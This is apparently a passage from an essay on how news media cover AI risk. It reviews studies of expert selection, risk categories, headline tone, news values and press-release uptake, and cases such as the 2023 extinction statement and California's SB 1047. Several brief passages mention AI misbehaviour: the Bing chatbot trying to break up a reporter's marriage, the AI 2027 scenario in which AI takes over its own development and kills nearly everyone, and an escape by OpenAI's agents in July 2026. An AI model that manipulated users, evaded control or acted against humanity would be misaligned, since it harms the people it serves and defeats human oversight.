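The measured effect behind this preference is smaller than the sentence suggests. Tetlock (2006), in *Expert political judgment*, reported that experts who weighed both sides of an argument were less in the limelight, with a correlation of 0.28. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) This habit of mind therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in prominence (0.28 squared). The figure also relates fame to a style of argument and not directly to accuracy, so a producer could not spot a bad forecaster by fame alone. Tetlock thinks that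 overconfident experts also seek out attention, so producers are not solely responsible for the pattern.

Philip Tetlock's account of how the media choose experts probably applies to AI, since a producer's need for a clear answer depends little on the subject. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he advises experts who want coverage to be "strident". Executives who promise that AI will end disease and campaigners who predict that it will end humanity can follow this advice equally easily.

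The finding on accuracy is harder to apply to AI risk. Tetlock could score his experts because their questions had an answer by a certain date. The same method works for a prediction that an AI system will do a particular job by a given year. But nobody can score a claim that AI might one day kill everyone, because the absence of a catastrophe so far is consistent with either a small or a large future risk. A warning may also prevent the outcome it describes, as Tetlock acknowledges. Some speakers on AI also influence what they predict, such as the head of a laboratory whose forecast of next year's model partly describes the laboratory's own plans.

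Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. Tetlock told WNYC that hedgehogs were over-represented among the people who had made the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years. His example of a hedgehog is Winston Churchill, who recognised the danger of Nazi Germany as early as 1933 but opposed self-government in India with the same conviction and was badly wrong. A newsroom that refused to quote confident speakers on AI would probably publish fewer false alarms and false promises, but it might also miss a correct warning.

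This is not a reason to ignore experts. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins points out that the experts in Tetlock's study easily outperformed a group of Berkeley undergraduates. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that the study made experts look worse than they are, because Tetlock left out questions they would have considered too easy. That is a fair defence of experts in general, but it is less reassuring for a reporter on AI risk, who mostly asks hard and disputed questions.

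### What limits reporters on AI

Marisa Porto, the journalism professor who complained about the lack of follow-up, told Straight Arrow News that even one day's delay can harm a story. AI companies release models and features so often that a newsroom has little time to examine one before the next arrives. This gives reporters a strong reason to return to an expert they have recently used. Charlie Warzel, who writes about technology for *The Atlantic*, described a "swarming effect" in which journalists take up a subject because everyone in their social media feed is discussing it.

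Lack of technical knowledge makes reporters more dependent on whoever answers the phone. Besides their 12 interviews, Fermiano and Goerg surveyed 90 journalists from 32 countries between June and September 2024. They asked what stops journalists in each respondent's region from reporting on AI in depth:

| Barrier | Share of journalists who named it |
|---|---|
| Lack of training in holding AI developers and users to account | 53% |
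| Poor understanding of basic AI concepts | 51% |
| Perceived complexity of the subject | 40% |
| Lack of awareness or support in the newsroom | 39% |
| Difficulty in getting data or sources | 34% |
| Too much AI hype | 18% |

In these answers, journalists describe their colleagues, perhaps more harshly than they would describe themselves. The respondents volunteered, and half had never written a story about AI. The Pulitzer Center runs training for journalists and wanted the research to guide its AI programme, so the prominence of training among the answers calls for some caution. None of the published answers concerns deadlines, so the survey can't show whether more time would improve a reporter's choice of speakers more than training would.

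Reporters also depend on companies for access. Some specialists Fermiano and Goerg interviewed said that outsiders could hardly ever verify a developer's claims, since the developer controls the system and the data. One complained that no journalists would come to hear a legal scholar speak about AI, because they were all at the company's conference. Companies also decide who gets an interview with the chief executive or an early look at a new model, which gives reporters a reason to stay on good terms with them. It is unknown how often this changes the choice of speaker.

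The survey suggests that company material is only part of what reporters read. News sites were named as a main source of information on AI by 63% of respondents, academic journals by 49%, social media posts by technology companies by 32%, and the industry's public relations by 31%. Journalists who learn about AI mainly from other journalists will tend to find the same names, even without a company press release.

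### What newsrooms have tried

Training is the most visible remedy. In April 2024 about 40 journalists attended the first session of the Pulitzer Center's AI Spotlight Series at the University of California, Berkeley, and the organisers hoped to reach 1,000 within two years, according to Nieman Lab's *Pulitzer’s AI Spotlight Series will train 1,000 journalists on AI accountability reporting* (2024). The Pulitzer Center now reports more than 3,000 participants in 80 countries, though that total includes members of civil society groups. The MacArthur Foundation's *AI for Journalists* describes separate courses for reporters on any beat, reporters who specialise in AI, and editors. The course for editors could affect the choice of speakers most, because an editor can give a reporter another day or ask for a different expert.

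The programme matches what journalists requested. In the 2024 survey, 60% of respondents wanted training on basic concepts and 38% wanted introductions to expert sources. But attendance figures don't show whether participants later quoted different people. To find out, a researcher could compare participants' articles from before and after the course with those of similar colleagues who did not attend.

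Another remedy is to share expertise, so that a political reporter with an AI story can ask a specialist colleague whom to call. The best evidence that a specialist AI desk would help comes from science desks. Leidecker-Sandmann and Lehmkuhl had earlier studied coverage of antibiotic resistance, pandemic flu and Ebola in six news outlets between 1993 and 2015. Science desks chose significantly more acknowledged scientists than other desks did. The comparison does not prove that the desk made the difference, since science reporters may also have covered the stories that most needed a scientist. A specialist desk also can't help if business and politics reporters don't consult it on their AI stories.

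Zvi Reich, an Israeli journalism scholar, told Time that journalists should assemble a "shadow board" of specialists for each major subject they cover, and consult it before deciding whether a story is worth doing. A single reporter could assemble a board on a quiet day, when experts' availability matters less. A reporter on AI risk could also include people who never send out press releases. Reich offers the idea as advice, without a trial to support it.

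The German Science Media Center has published guides for reporters without such a board on how to judge experts in sociology and philosophy at short notice. Citation counts are a disputed measure of quality in both fields. Many people who assess the social effects of AI come from these or similar fields.

Tetlock proposes that someone keep a public record of what pundits predict and how often they are right. News organisations have shown little enthusiasm for the idea. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that, according to a well-connected reporter, a large media company in the Washington area started collecting such records but abandoned the project, supposedly because readers weren't interested.

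## Which risks are reported, and in what tone

Researchers who have counted what AI articles report found few predictions of catastrophe, which is surprising if reporters prefer confident, quotable speakers. In a count covering 27 countries, only 7% of the articles that described any harm from AI described an existential one. But headlines became more anxious after ChatGPT's release, and some of the most widely read items of 2023 were about the end of humanity.

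### Where extinction ranks among the risks

Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos made the 27-country count for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 in an online news database for 41 terms, such as "chatbot" and "deepfake". They kept only national news sites and removed those that a rating service classes as unreliable or satirical, which left 42,853 articles that their software could download. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarised each negative effect in one sentence, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand to create the categories, and the model then sorted the rest.

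| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, interference in elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination, breach of copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, abuse, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
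| Environmental | Use of energy and water | 1.9% |

An article can count in several rows. Existential risk ranks fifth of six, and it has an even smaller share of all AI coverage, appearing in about 1,180 of the 42,853 articles the team collected (under 3%).

Existential risk ranks low partly because some other categories are broader. "Societal" combines jobs, fraud, elections and the troubles of journalism, while "existential" covers little besides existential risk itself. In the hand-sorted sample, which used 30 narrower kinds of harm, existential risk came eighth with 38 summaries, just ahead of discrimination with 37. The team left six of its 12 broad categories out of the ranking because GPT-4o was too inaccurate at identifying them.

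The figure of 7.2% is probably a little too high, because the researchers disagreed with GPT-4o on a quarter of the summaries it classed as existential threats. The team's published instructions define this category with text about unequal access to AI, apparently pasted in from another category. GPT-4o seems to have gone by the category's name instead, since it found 95% of the summaries that the researchers had classed as existential. The category is also broader than extinction, as it includes wars and cyber conflicts that follow a loss of control.

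### Six countries, and the American left and right

In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used different categories, sorting 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa into seven types of risk. They drew on the same database and the same months as in their first study, so the two samples probably overlap and the second does not independently confirm the first.

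Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common type of risk in the United States (37% of articles) and South Africa (45%). Misuse by criminals, propagandists and other malicious people was the most common in the other four countries, including Britain (38%). The scheme counts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 14% to 21% of articles, depending on the country. That category also covers chatbots that make mistakes and systems whose decisions nobody can explain, so the 20% for the United States doesn't measure how many articles were about extinction.

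Allaham and his colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning. Right-leaning outlets such as the *Daily Caller* and *RedState* reported misuse in 43% of their articles, compared with 36% for left-leaning outlets such as *Slate* and *Vox*. Right-leaning outlets also reported discrimination or toxic content more often (36% against 25%). Left-leaning outlets gave more attention to social, economic and environmental harms (37% against 26%).

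Two articles in the same category could describe opposite complaints. On discrimination, right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots that favoured the left, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and a facial-recognition error that led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. On safety, left-leaning outlets concentrated on weak safeguards in existing chatbots, and right-leaning outlets on AI that might wipe out humanity. In the 27-country study, existential risk also appeared more often in articles from right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in those from left-leaning ones (6.8%). These figures cover all mentions, though, and an outlet may mention a prediction to ridicule it.

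### The tone of whole articles

Tone has to be measured separately from which risks are reported, because a reporter can describe a modest harm in a frightening way. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students recorded whether each article gave more prominence to the benefits of AI or to its costs. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of articles and costs in 37%. The *Journal*, which supplied almost half of the sample, leaned towards benefits, while the other two newspapers leaned towards costs.

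Few articles included promises of an AI revolution, and these were usually one or two sentences from somebody with a stake in the product. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common. The most common drawback, mentioned in 53% of articles, was that the technology did not work well enough. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

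The tone varied greatly with the speakers. Vicsek and her colleagues separated people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers developing it, from everyone else. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake, 71% emphasised benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited none of them. The speakers did not necessarily cause this difference, because a reporter covering a product launch has a favourable subject as well as company speakers close at hand. In the *New York Times*, 38% of the articles that cited only people with a stake still emphasised costs, because the journalists added their own criticism. The figure for the *Journal* was 7%.

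News tends to be negative, so the tone of AI coverage is hard to interpret without a comparison. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to judge the tone of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects. The articles were published by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, which was more than twice the rate in any other region but a lower share than the 41% of North American articles on other subjects. The comparison is imperfect because the articles on other subjects also came from a search for "AI" and were not a random sample of the news.

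Piper and Pearman also had the models extract a one-sentence moral from each article. Morals that urged caution were 15 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere. The gap shrank to five points once the researchers adjusted for the difference in negativity between regions. Most of the extra caution therefore accompanies a generally more negative style of reporting, though some of it seems to be specific to AI.

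João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage of AI in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, journalists presented AI's arrival as unavoidable and its course as uncertain, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over the outcome. Magalhães and Smit rejected the idea that the newspapers had simply hyped AI. All three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Such comparisons can give an article about regulation or business an apocalyptic tone even when the article isn't about extinction, and a count of risk categories may miss them.

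### More anxious headlines

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, compared newspaper headlines about AI from the six months before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 with those from the six months after it. Across ten newspapers in the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany, the number of these headlines rose from 273 to 1,409. Their wording became less positive and more negative, but positive headlines outnumbered negative ones in both periods.

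Sanguinetti and Palomo also built an index of "AI anxiety" from nine features of a headline. A headline scores higher if, for example, AI is the grammatical subject, the verb describes a human action, the sentence is about the future, no person or place appears by name, or there is a reference to a danger such as an AI uprising. The index rose by 10.6% overall, but it fell by 6.8% in the five national newspapers and rose by 61.4% in the five regional ones.

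The regional figure probably exaggerates how much the newspapers changed. Four of the five rose by between 16% and 59%, less than the group as a whole. The mix of newspapers seems to explain this. *La Voz de Galicia*, the calmest of the ten, supplied about three quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT and about a third afterwards, when newspapers such as the *Manchester Evening News* began to cover AI much more. This shift would have raised the regional average even if no newspaper had changed its style.

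The index also captures much besides fear. A headline such as "Will a chatbot write your next love letter?" would score on several features without mentioning any danger. *AnthroScore* (2024) found that news headlines describe AI in more human terms than research abstracts do, with verbs such as "beat", "hire" and "fool". Such wording is dramatic, but it can appear in cheerful stories as well as alarming ones.

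The psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues looked for moral language in 69,890 American headlines from 2018 to 2024. In a summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), they report that headlines treated AI as a moral issue at least as much as genetically modified food and vaccines, which have provoked moral opposition for decades. Moral language rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. But such language can concern present harms rather than catastrophe, as when a headline accuses a company of stealing artists' work.

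In *The Increasing Negativity and Emotionality of News Media Headlines*, Rozado analysed 23 million headlines on all subjects from 47 outlets popular in the United States and found that they grew more negative between 2000 and 2019. This trend could explain part of a slow rise in negative AI headlines, but not a jump within a few months of one product's release.

### Media panic or free advertising

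Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied public debate about technology for two decades, thinks the press spread a panic about AI. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she describes the media of 2023 as "flooded with doomsday scenarios". Her examples include *Time*'s June 2023 cover, which announced "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word. She argues that news outlets offer a false choice between utopia and apocalypse, and that the apocalypse has received far more attention. She says this is mainly because people pay more attention to threats than to good news, and because reporters repeat warnings without explaining the movements and donors behind them.

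Much of her evidence concerns readership. A *Guardian* journalist reported that an article on the worst outcomes of AI had attracted five times as many readers as a companion article on the best outcomes. A *Financial Times* essay warning that "God-like" AI could destroy the human race was the most-read story on the newspaper's website the day it appeared. A Microsoft executive called a reporter's disturbing conversation with the company's Bing chatbot one of the most-read stories in the history of the *New York Times*. That story was alarming because the chatbot had tried to break up the reporter's marriage, but it did not predict extinction.

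Weiss-Blatt's evidence on the amount of alarming coverage is weaker. She cites *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins's analysis of 671 British headlines from January to May 2023, and notes that only 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. The other 87% were not all about doom, since a headline can also report a lawsuit, a new product or cheating in schools. Roe and Perkins describe coverage that swings between promise and danger. Weiss-Blatt acknowledges that journalists cover the possibilities between utopia and apocalypse, but complains that these receive too little attention. She also thought that the mood had shifted from threat towards opportunity by the time she wrote, which suggests that the panic was temporary.

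Other critics think the press has been too kind to the industry. They can point to the dominance of product news in the British study of 2018, the 71% in Vicsek and her colleagues' count, and the steady majority of positive headlines in Sanguinetti and Palomo's. Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of large technology companies, even when they were critical, by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they could have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. This criticism would also apply to many frightening stories, which warn that AI might kill everyone but still present its arrival as something nobody can stop.

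Both complaints can be accurate because they mostly concern different parts of the news, but the evidence doesn't support either as a description of all AI news. The complaint about free advertising rests on routine coverage, such as launches, investments and new uses of AI, which fills most of the space. The complaint about panic rests on a small number of covers, essays and front pages that reached an unusually large audience.

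### The average article and the front page

Extinction's share of articles can be much smaller than its share of what people read. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles about AI in a year, and 30 of them are about extinction, close to the share in the 27-country collection. If each extinction article has 10,000 readers and each of the others has 2,000, extinction accounts for 300,000 of 2.24 million readings, or 13%. If one of the 30 goes on the front page and reaches two million people instead, extinction accounts for more than half of all readings, but still only 3% of the articles counted in a content analysis.

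Alarming items also cluster in time, so an average over almost three years combines the weeks after the one-sentence statement of May 2023 with months in which hardly anyone discussed extinction. And when the number of headlines about AI rises fivefold, as it did in Sanguinetti and Palomo's sample, readers can see five times as many alarming ones even if the proportion stays the same.

These counts are therefore good evidence against the claim that AI news is mostly doom, but much weaker evidence against the claim that outlets favour sweeping statements. Editors can favour a story by placing it prominently as well as by publishing many like it, and none of the studies weighted articles by position or audience. The studies also counted subjects or tone without recording whether a claim came with its reasoning and conditions, so a 5,000-word examination of the arguments about extinction counts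 as much as a report that quotes one frightening sentence.

All of the studies cover news from before 2026, though some were published that year. Vicsek and her colleagues' article appeared in January 2026 but covers a year that ended five months before ChatGPT's release. Piper and Pearman's study, published in October 2026, includes articles only up to September 2024. The two studies by Allaham and his colleagues stop in October 2024, and the analysis of moral language also stops that year. None of them covers the autumn of 2026, when AI led the evening news on ABC and NBC. An escape like that of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was still a hypothetical danger for most of the journalists in these samples.

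## Why sweeping statements get more coverage than policy proposals

Counting AI articles by subject shows how often they mention extinction, but not whether a warning alone gets into the news more easily than a plan for dealing with the danger. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing coverage of AI statements and AI proposals. The second and third premises of the argument therefore rest on analogies with other subjects and on individual cases. The analogies reasonably support the second premise, that outlets favour sweeping statements, although some of the effects are small and one is in the opposite direction. There is much less evidence for the third premise, that these statements push policy detail out of the news.

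### A warning and a proposal on the same day

Suppose a well-known researcher publishes two texts on the same morning. The first warns that AI could kill everyone within ten years. The second proposes that a national agency license any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers would give outside testers access 60 days before release, small firms would be exempt, and the rules would start in two years, once the agency had hired its staff.

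In *The Structure of Foreign News*, the Norwegian peace researchers Galtung and Ruge (1965) described most of the features that favour warnings over policy proposals. They compared choosing news to turning a radio dial, where a listener notices signals that are strong, clear and unexpected, and they proposed 12 factors that make an event more likely to become news. One is "frequency", the time an event takes. A murder fits between two issues of a daily newspaper, but a dam takes much longer to build, so the newspaper reports only its inauguration. A warning is complete on the day somebody makes it and can itself be the reason for a story. A licensing scheme takes years to draft and amend, and gives a daily newspaper only a few events to report, such as a vote or a signature.

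Another factor is clarity. A reporter can repeat the warning in one clause without changing its meaning, but if she leaves out the licensing scheme's computing threshold or its exemption for small firms, she describes a different proposal. Galtung and Ruge also expected news to present events as the actions of particular people. A story about the warning can focus on the researcher, while the licensing scheme involves an agency, testers and dozens of companies.

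Mentioning danger also helps a statement get coverage, and Galtung and Ruge suggested a reason besides people's taste for bad news. Harmful events usually fit the news cycle better than constructive ones because they happen faster. An accident can kill in a moment, while raising a child takes many years. Prevention is at an even greater disadvantage, because a safety rule that works may produce no event at all.

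*What is news?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2016) added conflict as a separate news value. The researcher's warning immediately contradicts AI companies and sceptical colleagues, so a reporter can get an opposing quotation within the hour. The proposal may cause conflict later, when it threatens somebody's business. Harcup and O'Neill also cite the media scholar Sigurd Allern, who argued that stories that cost a lot to pursue are less likely to make the news. A reporter can check little about a forecast for the next decade beyond who made it and why. To report the proposal properly, a journalist would have to find out whether the agency has the legal power to issue licences and whether 60 days is long enough for the tests.

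Galtung and Ruge derived these factors by reasoning and warned that they had not demonstrated them. Harcup and O'Neill (2001) quoted that warning in *What Is News?* before testing the list on 1,276 lead stories from three British newspapers. For their 2016 study, they read 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014. They found bad news in 62% of the stories, surprise in 49% and entertainment in 47%. Magnitude, which covers large numbers of people and large potential impact, appeared in only 23%. The size of a danger may therefore help a warning less than its strangeness does. But Harcup and O'Neill looked only at published stories, and a reporter can emphasise the bad news in a story that an editor chose for another reason. Researchers also need to know which texts journalists ignored to learn what gets a text into the news.

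### What headline trials found

Upworthy, an American website famous for clickbait, tested its headlines by showing different versions to visitors at random and counting the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) started with 22,743 of these trials, run between January 2013 and April 2015, and analysed the 12,448 that compared at least two different headlines for one story. Because the story stayed the same, the trials isolate the effect of the wording much better than comparing popular and unpopular articles would.

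Each additional negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so 100,000 views brought about 1,390 clicks, and one more negative word would have added about 32. An editor would hardly notice this in a single article, but it could influence the style of a website that tests every headline. Clicks may also affect which stories newsrooms choose. Harcup and O'Neill cite a study that found such an effect at the five largest newspapers in the Netherlands.

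Headlines with more words associated with fear got slightly fewer clicks, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Words associated with sadness attracted readers, and words associated with anger made no clear difference. This complicates the argument about AI, because a warning of extinction is more frightening than sad. Robertson and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found fear effective because they measured sharing, which is public, whereas clicking is private. People do share negative articles more, according to *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, although negativity is broader than fear.

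Upworthy's readers also clicked more often on longer headlines than on shorter ones. Stories about government and the economy got fewer clicks than stories about entertainment or people, but they gained the most from negative words. An editor with an article about an AI bill would thus have a good reason to put the danger in the headline. That could mislead people who read only the headline, but it would not remove any details of the bill from the article.

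### The nine-second sound bite

Television limits a speaker's words much more tightly. Hallin's *Sound Bite Democracy* measured how long American network news let people talk without interruption in its coverage of presidential campaigns. The average for candidates and other prominent people fell from 48.9 seconds in 1968 to 8.9 seconds in 1988, and the average for ordinary voters fell from 13.6 seconds to 4.2. Nearly a quarter of all sound bites lasted a minute or more in 1968, while only 4% lasted 20 seconds or more in 1988. Adatto's separate study, also titled *Sound Bite Democracy*, found almost the same fall for candidates alone, from 42.3 seconds to 9.8.

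At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a speaker can say about 120 words in 48.9 seconds and about 22 in 8.9 seconds. The longer time is enough to name a danger, propose a rule and explain an exception, but most people will have to choose one of these if they have only 22 words.

Hallin gives three causes for the change. Producers had become better at editing and graphics. After Vietnam and Watergate, journalists were less willing to hand the programme over to politicians. And once local stations discovered that news could make money, competition for viewers encouraged a faster pace. He does not think the old style was better in every way. Some of the long excerpts of 1968 were empty, such as 43 seconds of Richard Nixon talking about his Aunt Olive, and reporters in 1988 did more to examine candidates' claims. A shorter sound bite leaves the reporter more time, which could go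 towards explaining a policy.

Speakers also adapted. In 1968, Nixon's television producer, Roger Ailes, timed his answers and coached him to shorten them. Hallin argues that if news programmes broadcast one-liners, campaigns will supply them, so when an argument is missing from coverage, the speaker may have dropped it before any journalist could hear it. Later research suggests that coverage continued to limit candidates' speech. In *Taking Television Seriously*, Bucy and Grabe found that network coverage of the elections from 1992 to 2004 spent more time showing candidates who could not be heard than showing candidates speaking.

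All of these figures concern American elections, and most are more than 30 years old. Some speakers on AI now get two hours on a podcast or in an online interview, but the evening newscasts that led with AI in September 2026 still have to fit the whole day's news into half an hour.

### Which press releases reached the news

Studies of press releases come closer to showing how journalists choose between a statement and a proposal, because they include the messages that journalists ignored. The sociologist Christopher Bail collected 1,084 press releases about Muslims from 120 American civil society organisations. He used plagiarism-detection software to compare them with 50,407 newspaper articles and television transcripts from 2001 to 2008. The news outlets included the *New York Times*, CNN and Fox, according to Colorlines' *Study Finds Negative Portrayals of Muslims Get More Media Attention*.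 Most of the organisations portrayed Muslims favourably, but hostile fringe groups that displayed fear and anger dominated the coverage.

Bail's results for Muslim organisations are more informative because they compare different messages from the same side. The organisations' press releases condemning terrorism were usually calm or mournful, and few journalists covered them. The organisations got more attention when they responded angrily to cases of discrimination, according to Live Science's *Negative Portrayals of Muslims Get More Media Attention*. Fame is unlikely to explain the difference. Emotion may not fully explain it either, since a case of discrimination also gives a reporter a new event, a victim and an opponent.

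Frightening messages seem to have done better with the journalists in Bail's study but not with Upworthy's readers. The subjects were too different to compare directly, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that newsrooms choose frightening messages only because audiences demand them.

Rachel Wetts, also a sociologist, used the same kind of software to study news coverage of climate change. She took a random sample of 1,768 press releases issued by American businesses, government bodies and advocacy groups between 1985 and 2013, and looked for their wording in almost 35,000 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*. About 14% of the releases that opposed climate action got coverage, compared with about 7% of those that supported it, according to Brown University's *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (2020).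 Business coalitions and trade associations got coverage for 16% of their releases, organisations specialising in science and technology for 2.9%, and other organisations for 9%.

A message can have twice the usual chance of coverage and still be a minority in the news. Only a tenth of the releases opposed climate action. If all the others supported it, newspapers would have covered 14 opposing releases and 63 supporting ones out of every 1,000. Opposing releases would have made up 10% of what organisations sent out and 18% of what newspapers used. Sweeping statements about AI could have a similar advantage without dominating the coverage, which would fit the small share of coverage about extinction in the content analyses.

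The closest evidence comes from *The Diffusion of a Debate* (Wetts, 2019), the thesis from which the climate study grew, although neither Bail nor Wetts sorted messages into sweeping statements and policy proposals. Wetts found that most organisations, including campaign groups, described climate change in technocratic terms, as a problem for experts and officials to manage. Most proposals for regulating AI use much the same terms. Press releases that appealed to people's values, emotions and identities got more coverage. So did those that fitted American ideas about rational behaviour in markets and, during economic downturns, those about people's economic well-being. A dry argument could therefore get more coverage if it matched what newspapers thought their readers cared about.

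The method probably exaggerates the advantage of quotable messages, because software that searches for copied wording will detect a slogan printed word for word but may miss a detailed plan that a reporter paraphrased.

### Two texts from May 2023

In late May 2023, Sam Altman put his name to a policy proposal and, eight days later, to a sweeping statement. The proposal was *Governance of superintelligence*, an OpenAI blog post he wrote with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The statement was the one-sentence warning about extinction that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had drafted.

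| | OpenAI's post, 22 May | Extinction statement, 30 May |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 800 words | 22 words |
| Names attached | Three leaders of OpenAI | More than 350 executives, researchers and others |
| Danger | Superintelligence, with a possible "existential risk" | Extinction |
| Who should act | Leading developers, governments and a new international authority | Nobody in particular |
| What they should do | Coordinate their work, perhaps limit the yearly growth of AI's abilities, and inspect, audit and restrict the most powerful systems | Treat the risk as a global priority |
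| Conditions | The authority would oversee only systems above a certain threshold | None |

The statement is almost exactly as long as the average sound bite of 1988. Reading OpenAI's post aloud would take more than five minutes.

News outlets in several countries reported both texts, but nobody has counted the articles about each, so it is unclear which got more coverage. Reporters did cover OpenAI's policy ideas. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* listed all three, including the limit on growth. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* quoted the passage about inspections and audits at length. The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, was especially popular. It is short and familiar, and it makes an abstract regulator easy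 to imagine.

Some outlets put the danger ahead of the policy. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* opened its summary with the warning that superintelligence "might wipe out humanity". The headline of *ChatGPT maker OpenAI calls for AI regulation, warning of existential risk* mentioned both, and the report listed the proposed authority's powers. Fortune (2023) summarized OpenAI's post and similar remarks by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as a call for governments to regulate AI, which is accurate but doesn't explain what kind of regulation OpenAI or Pichai wanted. Even the lawyer Ralph Losey, who republished OpenAI's text in full in *Open AI’s Statement on the Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), added images of Pandora's box being opened.

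The extinction statement was so short that an outlet could print all of it, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) did, but some journalists still changed its meaning. The signatories had described extinction as a risk that deserved priority, while Gizmodo's *AI leaders warn technology will destroy the world* (2023) presented it as a certainty in its headline. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, wrote of threats "on par with" nuclear warfare and pandemics, which readers could take as a comparison of how likely or how severe the dangers are. The Center for AI Safety had invited that reading with the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

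WHYY's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* began by telling readers that it was "time to impose limits" on AI, a demand the signatories had not made. The statement deliberately contains no limits. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long menu of possible measures "dilutes the message". In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped the statement would open up discussion of the most severe risks. The organisers, not news editors, left out policy proposals, because they had decided that the statement would get more signatures and attention without them.

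One weakness of this comparison is that the signatories differed. Altman was equally famous on both dates, but 350 signatories are more newsworthy than three, and leaders of rival companies rarely sign anything together. A fairer test would have used a policy proposal signed by the same 350 people.

### A pause, a story and a fight

The pause letter of March 2023, published two months before the May statement, had more than 1,000 signatories (Goudarzi, 2023). It was a policy proposal, though one with few details, and it was among the biggest AI stories of the year. It had famous signatories, an immediate conflict with the companies and a demand that fits into one clause. Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) introduced the May statement by referring back to that demand. The letter's coverage suggests that journalists avoid complicated proposals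 rather than proposals in general, and most proposals that could become law are complicated.

A long and complicated text can also get wide coverage if it is written as a story. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors. It runs to dozens of pages, with technical supplements on computing power, security and the speed of AI research. Its main text is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over the work of improving AI. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. The *New York Times* wrote about it on the day it appeared, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, said in an interview the next month that he had read it.

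Length clearly did not stop *AI 2027* from reaching the public, because it was written with the features of news: characters, a race between the United States and China, and a catastrophe with a date. Kokotajlo's own median estimate had already moved to 2028 by the time of publication, but the title named only 2027, and many people remembered the document as a prediction about that year. *AI 2027* was presented as a forecast and explicitly not as a recommendation, so it is not a counterexample to the third premise. It shows that detailed reasoning can reach the public inside a story, but it isn't evidence that detailed policy can do the same.

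California's SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with the critics' claim that policy proposals get less coverage. The bill, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic damage. It became national news even though it had thresholds, exemptions and a slow timetable.

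Reporters covered the bill as a fight. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi opposed it, while Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton supported it. The sides didn't follow the usual political and commercial loyalties, so each new endorsement was a small surprise. The legislature's votes in August and Governor Gavin Newsom's veto on 29 September gave reporters occasions to write about it. Many articles concentrated on who was on which side, but reporters had to explain something about the bill to describe the fight over it, so ordinary news stories told readers about the $100 million threshold and the safety tests.

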